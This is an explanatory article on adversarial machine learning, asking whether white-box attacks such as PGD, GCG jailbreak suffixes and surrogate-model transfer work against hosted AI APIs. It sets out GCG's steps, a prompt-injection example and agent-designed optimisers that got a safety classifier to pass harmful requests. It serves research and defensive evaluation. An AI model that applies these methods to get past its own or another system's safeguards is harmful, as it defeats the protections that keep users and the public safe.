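# Whether white-box adversarial attacks work against hosted AI APIs

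## What an attacker can see of an AI model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them. In the best-known attacks, someone deliberately alters an image or a piece of text so that the model gives an output its developer did not intend. Researchers compute many of these altered inputs from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. But most widely used models run behind a hosted API, an interface through which a company answers queries while keeping the weights on its own machines.

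A paper may report near-total success against a model whose weights anyone can download. That result doesn't show whether a different model, which a company sells access to through an API, is vulnerable, because the researchers had their target's weights, which the company's customers lack. How much this difference matters depends on what an outsider can see of the hosted model and what they can compute from it.

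### Basic terms

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing to an official vocabulary. It defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. In a typical case, a few faint pixel changes to a photograph of a cat make a classifier label it as a toaster.

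A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a tutoring model to withhold final answers. A pupil who gets the answer by adding a string of odd characters to the question has jailbroken the model.

In a prompt injection, a model reads material that contains instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, hidden text on the page says to praise a brand of butter, and the summary praises the butter. The user is often the victim of this kind of attack, which NIST calls *indirect* prompt injection because its broader term also covers users who type the overriding instructions themselves.

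Attackers find many of these inputs by optimisation, searching for an input that makes a chosen number, the loss, small. If the pupil wants the tutor's reply to begin with "Seven", a suitable loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that word. This is about 4.6 when the probability is 1% and about 0.7 when it is 50%. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that part changes. If the entry for one pixel of the cat photograph is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.003, so the attacker darkens it. The gradient for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 entries, and someone with the weights can get all of them from one backward calculation through the network.

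Papers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. If the tutor gives away 65 of 100 answers under attack, the ASR is 65%. If it would have given 40 of those answers to pupils who simply asked, the gain over the baseline is only 25 percentage points. Best-of-n counting also inflates the figure, because a case counts as a success if any of n attempts succeeds. An attack that works 5% of the time reaches 64% after 20 independent attempts. The ASR also depends on who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the judge. The judge can be a person, another model or a rule that looks for certain words, and it is often a poor measure of what the researchers care about.

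### Levels of access

An attacker who holds the model's weights has the strongest position. They can compute the probability of any output, the loss and the exact gradient, as often as their hardware allows and without the developer noticing. This is called white-box access, and it includes everything an attacker could see with weaker access to the same model. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a paper about breaking a published defence, uses this point to reject designers' claim that gradient-free attacks were out of scope, because anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them and use only the loss.

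NIST's taxonomy defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. It classes an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as gray-box. Read literally, that makes most attacks on downloadable language models gray-box. Attackers don't need the training data to compute gradients, which is presumably why few attack papers make this distinction.

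With less access, an attacker can see numerical scores but not the model's weights. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and some image services return confidence scores. If these numbers cover the output the attacker wants, the attacker can get the loss for any input, but not the gradient. The attacker can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the input and measuring how the score changes, which takes many queries.

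An API that reveals only some of a model's output probabilities can still let an attacker work out the rest. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an interface that reveals only the log probability of the most likely token but lets customers raise or lower the odds of other tokens. Repeated queries then determine the log probability of any chosen token, and the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who went further, using queries to derive the previously unknown internal width of production language models and, up to symmetries, one layer of their weights. This is still far less than an attacker would need to compute a gradient through the whole network.

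A fine-tuning interface doesn't fit neatly into this order. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model further on them, and the customer queries the result. The provider's machines compute the gradients for that training, and the provider need not reveal them. The customer can influence the weights without seeing them. NIST accordingly classifies public fine-tuning APIs under "model control", together with openly accessible weights, and notes that attackers use this capability to remove a model's refusals. An attacker who succeeds may not need an adversarial input.

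Ordinarily, the service returns only text or a label. The attacker can see whether an attempt worked, and can send the same prompt repeatedly to estimate how often a given reply appears, but has no score to show whether a failed attempt came close.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker sees less of a model's output. They ran an image classifier themselves, limited which outputs the attack could use, and tried to push each image into a randomly chosen wrong class by making small changes to its pixels. With the probabilities of all classes, they succeeded on 99.2% of images, at a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, they succeeded on 93.6%, at a median of 49,624 queries. With only the top label, they still succeeded on 90%,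 but the median rose to about 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with all the probabilities. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price the paper quotes for one commercial image API of the time, the median label-only attack would have cost around $6,500.

Those query counts are out of date. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though not necessarily for the same hard task of making the classifier output a chosen wrong class.

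More information about a model also does not guarantee a stronger published attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for services that return scores for a few top classes, as many real services do. The paper introduced a better attack for this setting, but an existing attack that used only the label still mostly beat it. Extra information increases what an attacker could compute, but nobody may have written an algorithm that uses it.

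With the least access, the attacker learns only whether a request got through. A hosted service may use a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them. The closest example in the survey by Suya and colleagues is a face-recognition tool that returns only match or mismatch. With one bit per query, an attacker can use trial and error and, in principle, slowly search for the boundary between what passes and what doesn't. The attacker may not be able to tell whether the model refused or the classifier blocked the exchange.

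Crude trial and error can still work. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimising anything.

### What papers mean by "black-box"

The meaning of "white-box" is fairly stable, but sources disagree about "black-box", and they disagree over the levels of access that matter for a hosted API. In NIST's usage, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and perhaps the ability to query it; how much information each answer contains is specified separately. Ilyas and colleagues use the term for an attacker who receives the probabilities of all classes. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a black-box attacker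 can obtain the probability of any sequence of words. In *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), a black-box attacker can obtain the model's loss on any text, and "gray-box" refers to access to logits, the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are computed.

*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) uses a strict definition of black-box access, in which the attacker sees only sampled outputs. Its grey-box attacker gets the same kind of output from the API but also knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and on how many examples, and has a set of similar data. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with models that use tools and act on a user's behalf, also limits black-box access to inputs and outputs, but its grey-box examples are compromised insiders and weak points in the supply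 chain. It says prompt injection and tool abuse are feasible with black-box access, while persistent backdoors often require more access.

All of these definitions are valid, but a "black-box" attack that needs the loss on arbitrary text can't run against a service that returns only text. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticized authors for using these words in different senses, and proposed listing what the attacker knows instead: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness at run time, and whether the attacker can query the model and what the queries return. Such a list is better than a label. As shorthand, "black-box" is best kept for an attacker who can only send inputs and see what the service returns, and "grey-box" for anything between that and access to the weights, including access to token probabilities and fine-tuning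 interfaces.

### Three claims behind "the attack works"

In the case of the company's service, someone who says that the attack in the paper works could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that a particular input works on the hosted service, meaning that someone sent it on a certain date, under certain settings, and the service produced the unwanted output. Only sending the input to the service can establish this claim, and it can stop being true as soon as the model or the screening around it changes.

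A broader claim is that the method could produce an input that works on the hosted system. This extends the results from cases someone has tried to cases nobody has. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the gap with two imaginary jailbreaking methods that score 65% and 40% on the same system. The first did better in this test, but it is the better method only if the test cases represent the wider population of interest and the judge measured the right thing. They also distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker constructs on the system under test, from transfer attacks, which the attacker constructs on a different one. The reader in the opening puzzle makes a larger leap than either involves, because the researchers both built and scored their attack on the open model, and the reader applies that score to a system that was not in the experiment.

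The broadest claim is that models of this kind share the weakness, and white-box work is well suited to testing it. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test how vulnerable a system is in the worst case, when the attacker knows everything about it. Near-total success on several unrelated open models would be decent evidence that the weakness is general, but it would not provide an input that works on a given service. A hosted model can share the weakness while the screening in front of it blocks the known ways to exploit it. Conversely, a single input sometimes gets through by luck, without a method for finding others.

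So the paper in the puzzle doesn't establish whether the company's service is broken or safe. Hiding the weights doesn't prevent every attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some inputs optimised on one language model also work on others, which makes open-weight models a feasible way into closed systems. The attacker works on a surrogate model, a stand-in the attacker fully controls, or on a surrogate ensemble, several stand-ins attacked at once with the same input. Sending the result unchanged to the target is a transfer attack. A query attack instead improves the input step by step using the target's responses. Suya and colleagues call attacks that combine surrogates with queries "hybrid".

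| Capability | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The weights of the model under attack | The exact effect on the loss of a small change to any part of the input |
| Surrogate | A model the attacker fully controls, either downloaded or trained for the purpose | Gradients of the stand-in, which may or may not resemble the target's |
| Transfer | An input computed on a surrogate, and one chance to submit it | A working input if the two models fail alike; no prior answers from the target are necessary |
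| Query feedback | Repeated queries, and answers that change with the input | An estimate of the target's gradient or a guide for trial and error, usually at a higher price as the answers get poorer |

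## What access to gradients provides

With images, a single gradient is often enough to produce an adversarial example almost at once. With text, the gradient only narrows the search for one, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can.

### Images: one large step or many small ones

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker picks a limit, ε, on how far any pixel may move. They then move every pixel by exactly that amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient:

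$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, θ the model's weights, y the correct label, and J the loss that the developer made small during training. The attacker wants J to rise, so that the classifier stops giving the correct label. (The number the attacker is making small is therefore −J.)

A linear classifier shows how much knowing the gradient's signs helps an attacker. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. The attacker may change each input by 0.01, so each change shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the gradient, all 10,000 shifts go the same way and the score moves by 1.0.

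An attacker who can't see the gradient might choose the signs at random. Most of the shifts then cancel, and the typical movement is 0.0001 × √10,000, or about 0.01. Using the gradient makes the movement about 100 times larger, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. If the classifier had the image right by a margin of 0.5, an attacker with the gradient would flip the label easily, while one choosing signs at random would need a result 50 standard deviations from the mean. The factor grows with the size of the image, reaching nearly 390 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has about 150,000 inputs.

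Goodfellow and colleagues used the same argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the average weight has size m and there are n inputs, the score moves by εmn. This grows with n even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. For a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Pixels changed by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which is large for a photograph but leaves a black-and-white digit readable.

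The method also worked on a neural network, which misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits. Training on such digits reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise was again much less effective, and a network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial ones.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can go past the best point or head in a direction that soon stops helping. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

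$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, and S is the set of allowed changes, for example those that change no pixel by more than ε. The projection Π resets any pixel that has changed too much to the nearest allowed value. Attackers usually run the procedure from several random starting points and keep the best result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the one-step method underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

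PGD could still get stuck at a mediocre solution, because repeatedly stepping in the direction that increases the loss doesn't guarantee reaching the highest loss possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very different altered images, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that such attacks rarely find. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs, so it best supports the conjecture for small images.

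### Text: the greedy coordinate gradient algorithm

A language model reads tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot change a token by a small amount, and neither formula above applies directly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient to choose candidate token substitutions and then runs the model to check them.

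The attacker leaves the request as it is and appends a suffix, typically 20 tokens long. The loss is the negative log probability that the model's reply begins with a chosen target, y, of H tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

For a jailbreak, the target is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. For the tutoring model, this might be a sentence announcing the final answer. A model that begins this way will often go on to comply. A suffix that produces one exact full answer is harder to find, and the attacker doesn't need it because many answers would do. Targeting only the first word is risky because a suffix could also make the model start agreeably by changing the subject to something harmless.

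Each step of the algorithm then goes as follows:

1. The attacker computes a gradient for each position in the suffix. The model represents a token internally as a "one-hot" vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the place of that token and 0 everywhere else. The loss has a slope with respect to every entry in this list, including the zeros. The slopes give a rough estimate of how the loss would change if another token took the current one's place.
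2. For each position, the attacker shortlists the tokens with the most promising slopes, 256 of them in the original experiments.
3. The attacker draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, 512 in the original experiments, and runs the model on each to get its exact loss.
4. The swap with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step starts from there.

The third step is necessary because the slopes describe tiny changes to the one-hot vector, while a real swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimate can be badly wrong for a change that large.

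With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps at each step, and testing each one takes a forward pass, or run of the model. GCG tries 512 swaps per step, so 500 steps take 256,000 forward passes and 500 gradient calculations. The whole attack therefore takes less than half the computation of one step that tries every swap. It is still slow. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports a computing time of 122 hours for running GCG on 100 requests.

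Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier optimisers on two downloadable chat models, using 100 exact-string tests and 100 behaviour tests. An attack passed an exact-string test if the model output a given harmful string word for word. It passed a behaviour test if the model only made a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, exact string | Vicuna-7B, single behaviour | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat, single behaviour |
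|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

GBDA, PEZ, AutoPrompt and GCG all use gradients, so access to gradients doesn't explain why their success rates differ. GBDA and PEZ treat the choice of token as continuous and then convert the result to real tokens, and they mostly failed. AutoPrompt is almost the same as GCG, but at each step it picks one position and tries replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of trials over all positions, which raised the rate of getting Llama-2 to output an exact target string from 3% to 57%.

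The researchers also optimised one suffix against 25 requests at once. On Llama-2, it worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 requests not used in the optimisation. Both rates were higher than the rate for suffixes tailored to single requests. These are all white-box scores. The researchers tested commercial chatbots separately, by sending them suffixes computed on open models.

### Newer models and optimisers designed by AI agents

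Tan, Li and colleagues ran GCG on three downloadable models newer than Vicuna-7B and Llama-2, which date from 2023, in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o judged the attack successful on 62.6% of harmful requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.5 billion parameters), 39.9% for LLaMA-3.2-1B (1 billion) and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion). GCG succeeded more often on requests for harmful code, with a rate of 12.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

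The paper attributes the decline to the size of the models. That may be right, but the three models came from three developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from differences in training. The search also used only 20,000 forward passes (100 candidates per step for 200 steps), compared with 256,000 in the original search by Zou and colleagues. The 4.0% result shows that white-box access doesn't guarantee success, but it is weak evidence of what a more determined attacker could do to the same model.

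*Claudini* (2026) gives some idea of how much a better search can add. The researchers gave AI agents a library of 33 published attack algorithms, a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget, and an instruction to keep improving on the best. In each of about 100 rounds, an agent read the earlier results, then wrote and ran a new optimiser. The agents wrote algorithms for finding attack suffixes, not the suffixes themselves. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

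One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers tested each algorithm on 40 harmful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear requests that the agent had not seen. The best published algorithm got 47.5% of them labelled as safe, while the best algorithms from two independent agent runs reached 75% and 80%. Getting past such a classifier is only part of an attack on a hosted system, since the model behind it could still refuse.

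In another experiment, the agent designed algorithms to make Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B output random sequences of ten tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist such attacks. An attack succeeded if the model output a single chosen word instead of following its user's instruction. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded in 82% after automated tuning.

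*Claudini* uses "transfer" here to mean that the algorithm carried over from the smaller models. The researchers computed new suffixes using Meta-SecAlign's weights and gradients, so the experiment didn't test a transfer attack, in which the suffix itself has to carry over.

*Claudini* attacks only models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, Meta-SecAlign at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which customers reach through APIs, were used only to design attacks. The paper says that the new algorithms require gradient access to the target and are not "a step change in jailbreak strength".

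The improvement was also uneven. On the random-sequence task, the two best agent-designed algorithms had an average loss of 1.85 over five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned competitor. But on Llama-2-7B they did worse than plain GCG with tuned settings (4.17 and 4.49 against 3.05). The agents mostly recombined published ideas and depended on having access to them. Claude's best loss on Qwen was 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 when the library contained only GCG.

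The same comparison gives a rough measure of how much gradients help with text. With equal compute and default settings, GCG reached an average loss of 4.43, while the best of four gradient-free methods reached 10.51. This probably exaggerates the advantage in real jailbreaks. To compare the optimisers alone, the researchers removed parts that some of the gradient-free methods rely on, such as feedback from a judge and carefully written prompts. Forcing an exact random sequence is also an unusually narrow goal, whereas many different replies can make a jailbreak succeed.

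### Where gradients mislead

A gradient can be useless even when the model is easy to fool. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image. Larger changes still get through, and some of them cause a wrong label. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence hides the gradient without removing the model's weakness.

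*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018 and whose designers claimed white-box security. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. If a defence includes a step such as rounding, the attacker runs the model normally but skips that step when computing the gradient, since the step's output is close to its input. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

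The paper also lists symptoms of masking. An attack without gradients may beat a white-box attack, or a single large step may beat many small ones. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. The success rate may not rise when larger changes are allowed, or may stay below 100% when changes are unlimited. Later researchers treated these symptoms as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked gradients show none of them. So a white-box attack may fail because the model is robust or because the gradient was bad.

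A further problem with language models is that the loss measures only how likely the target opening is, so an attack can reach a low loss and still not get a harmful answer. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) ran GCG 800 times on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled every reply by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Where the loss was lower, the models refused outright less often but more often gave an incomplete answer or one that strayed from the request, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Even when the researchers wrote the target opening into the reply themselves, which amounts to a loss of zero, the models often did not go on to give a real answer.

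Automated judges counted many failed attacks as successes. On Gemma-2, they put the success rate as high as nearly 40%, compared with 10% from hand labels. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the success rate was 93.3% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies.

GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard target opening with ones that suited each model and tended to lead to complete answers. The weights and gradients were the same. The researchers added that none of the replies contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet.

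Liao and Sun found another reason why a suffix with a low loss can fail. The loss adds up all the tokens of the target, but the model writes its reply one token at a time, and the first matters most. In a ten-token target, for example, the first token might have a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%, given the ones before it. The average loss per token is then only about 0.47, but the model will begin the target in just one reply out of a hundred. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix with the lowest loss worked for 20% of 30 requests. When they tested every suffix GCG had tried during the search, at least one worked for 77% of the requests. This is best-of-n counting with a very large n, and each suffix tested against a hosted API would require a query.

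These papers report very different success rates for nominally the same attack. For single requests on Llama-2, GCG's success rate is 56% in Zou and colleagues' tests, 20% in Liao and Sun's, and about 10% in Zhu and colleagues'. The requests and settings differed somewhat, and so did the standard for success. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt as a success, while Zhu and colleagues required a complete, faithful answer.

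The loss also does not show how widely a suffix will work. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed more than 1,000 suffixes, each optimised by GCG for one request to Gemma2. Most of them also worked on over 2% of other harmful requests, but the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Lowering the loss further can even make an attack less effective against other models. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success against models not used in the optimisation rose during the first half and then declined, while the loss on the attacked models kept falling.

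### Why defenders still test with gradients

For defenders, the case for gradients rests on an asymmetry. One working attack is enough to refute a claim that a model is robust, but no number of failed attacks proves it. A defender who wants failures to mean something should therefore use the strongest attacks available. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

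The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the allowed change δ that does the most damage to an image x with label y, and the developer solves the outer problem by choosing weights θ that keep this damage small on average. If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low average would guarantee that few allowed changes of any kind fool the model. PGD solves it only approximately, so a PGD test only estimates worst-case accuracy, and a better attack could lower the estimate.

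The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much effort goes into the attack. *Claudini* found that automated tuning alone cut plain GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, so a defence that survives GCG at its default settings may survive only because of those settings. The paper argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks designed by agents. That seems reasonable when a defender claims protection against attackers who have the weights. It is stricter than necessary for a claim about API customers, though a defence that met it would be more convincing there too.

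Testing a model without its gradients can overstate its robustness. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD correctly classified 64% of small colour photographs altered by transfer and other black-box attacks, but only 46% when the attacker had the network's own gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients* later attacked the same defence independently and measured 47%, which supports the lower figure. A company that hosts a model has the weights and can run both kinds of test, while its customers can run only the black-box kind.

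## Surrogate models as stand-ins for the hidden model

An attacker with only API access can't compute gradients through the hosted model, but can compute them through a surrogate and use them to craft an adversarial input. Whether that input also works on the hosted model depends a great deal on how the attacker got the surrogate.

### Where surrogates come from

The simplest surrogate is an unmodified public model. The attacker downloads one that does roughly the same job as the target and attacks it, assuming that the two models fail on the same inputs.

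An attacker who can query the target can instead train a surrogate on its answers, which are labels for a classifier and replies for a language model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a narrow version for jailbreaks, in which the attacker fine-tunes the surrogate on harmful requests paired with the target's responses. The surrogate then only has to resemble the target on the kind of request the attacker cares about. The attacker has to query the target to collect these responses, and the provider can see those queries.

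Some developers sell access to one model and publish the weights of another. An open-weight model from the same developer or family may share training data, a token vocabulary and safety training with the hosted one. The match is closest when the hosted model is a fine-tuned copy of an open one, since the attacker can then download nearly all of the target's weights.

An attacker can also combine several models into a surrogate ensemble by adding up their losses:

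$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ensemble}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_k(x)$$

Here K is the number of surrogates and x is the input. To make the sum small, x has to work reasonably well on most of the models, so it is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. Each step takes about K times as much computation as it would with one surrogate.

### The first attacks on hosted classifiers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, carried out the first full attack of this kind on a hosted model. Their target was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. It ran on the servers of MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted models for its customers, and it returned only a label for each image. The attack had four steps:

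1. The researchers collected a small starting set of images. In one run they used 150 digits from a standard test set, and in another they used 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.
2. They sent each image to MetaMind and recorded the label.
3. They trained a neural network of their own on the images and labels.
4. They made a new image from each old one, added the new images to the set, and went back to step 2.

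The formula for the new images was

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\right)$$

where O(x) is the label that MetaMind gave to image x, F is the researchers' own network, and F with the subscript O(x) is its score for that label. The step size λ was a tenth of the brightness range. The gradient shows in which direction the local network's output changes fastest, so the researchers spent their queries on images that were informative about where one digit ends and another begins. When they tried random noise around the starting images instead, the local network failed to learn the task.

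After six rounds, the 100 starting images had grown to 6,400. The local network classified only 81.2% of real test digits correctly in the first run and 67.0% in the trackpad run, compared with the 94.97% MetaMind reported for the target. The researchers then used the fast gradient sign method on the local network to change each pixel of 10,000 test digits by 30% of the brightness range, and sent the altered digits to MetaMind. The hosted model misclassified 84.24% of them in the first run and 78.72% in the trackpad run.

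So a surrogate can work without being good at the task, as long as it changes its answer in roughly the same places as the target. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy.

The researchers repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. This time they also tried logistic regression as a surrogate, a much simpler model that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. The table gives the share of altered digits that each hosted model misclassified.

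| Queries to train the surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.19% | 87.44% | 88.94% | 84.50% |
| 2,000, more selectively chosen | 95.83% | 95.68% | 97.72% | 91.57% |
| 6,400 | 96.43% | 96.78% | 92.05% | 97.17% |

The best-known results are misclassification rates of 96.19% for Amazon's hosted model and 88.94% for Google's, each achieved with only 800 queries (100 starting digits, doubled three times). Both models misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, so the attacks raised the error rates by roughly 88 and 81 percentage points.

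The middle row shows the effect of two refinements. The researchers periodically reversed the direction of the step in the formula, and after the third round they extended only a random sample of the images. Without sampling, the number of queries doubles every round, so ten rounds would take 102,400 queries instead of 3,600.

The attacker uses those queries to build the surrogate, and can then alter any number of images without querying the target again. The label-only attack that Ilyas and colleagues measured typically needed millions of queries per image, although its task was harder.

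### Why these were easy targets

The researchers created the "Amazon" and "Google" models themselves by uploading a standard collection of digits to each company's platform, which automatically trained a model on it. The platforms hid the weights, so this was a real test of black-box access. But the researchers knew exactly what data the targets had learned from, and in most runs they started the surrogate with digits from the same collection. The trackpad run best addresses this concern, since its starting images came from elsewhere and the success rate fell by less than six points.

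The task was also easy to attack. A digit image has 28 by 28 pixels and ten possible labels, and people can still read it after the brightness of every pixel has changed by 30% of the full range. A change of that size would be obvious on a photograph. Smaller changes worked far less well. In tests on a digit classifier that the researchers trained, the attack fooled the target on 85% of images when pixel brightness changed by half the range, but on only 22% when it changed by a quarter.

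Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression, so the 96.19% came from a surrogate of the same type as the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured how much this helps. They trained five digit classifiers of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images and tried attacks computed on one against the others. More than 94% of the attacks carried over between logistic regression models, but as few as 49% did between some pairs of neural networks.

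Attacks computed on other types of model fooled a neural network even less often, at most about 12% of the time. Most of today's hosted models are very large neural networks, so the 49% and 12% figures are a better guide to them than the 96% figure, though all three come from tests on digits.

### Whether copying a model's answers copies its weaknesses

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Papernot and colleagues' attack was a small-scale example, and it worked for digit recognition. The evidence that this approach works for language models is mixed.

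The GCG paper helped spread the idea that attacks transfer better from a surrogate trained on the hidden model's outputs. Zou and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes computed partly on Vicuna, an open chat model, worked better on OpenAI's GPT models than on other companies' models. They suggested that this might be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, but they did not test this by comparing Vicuna with an otherwise identical model trained on other data.

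*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) came closer to such a comparison. The researchers created jailbreaks on a student model before and after distillation, then measured how often each set worked on a target model. The jailbreaks created after distillation worked more often, even when the training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. An attacker might therefore improve a surrogate with ordinary questions, which a provider has less reason to block.

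Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) had earlier got a much less encouraging result for attackers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had built from the same base. Their surrogate therefore had both the chat model's starting weights and its replies, which is more than a customer of a closed API could normally get.

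The student learned to refuse unsafe requests almost as reliably as the teacher. Across five sets of these requests, it gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2%, and the teacher to none. But the student was much easier to attack. GCG broke it within a few optimisation steps, while attacking the teacher was slow and difficult, even using the teacher's own gradients.

A fragile student could still be a useful surrogate if suffixes found on it also worked on the teacher. Meade and colleagues also tested this, computing suffixes on 21 sources (single models or ensembles), including the student. Even the best source other than the teacher itself produced almost no gain over the baseline on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

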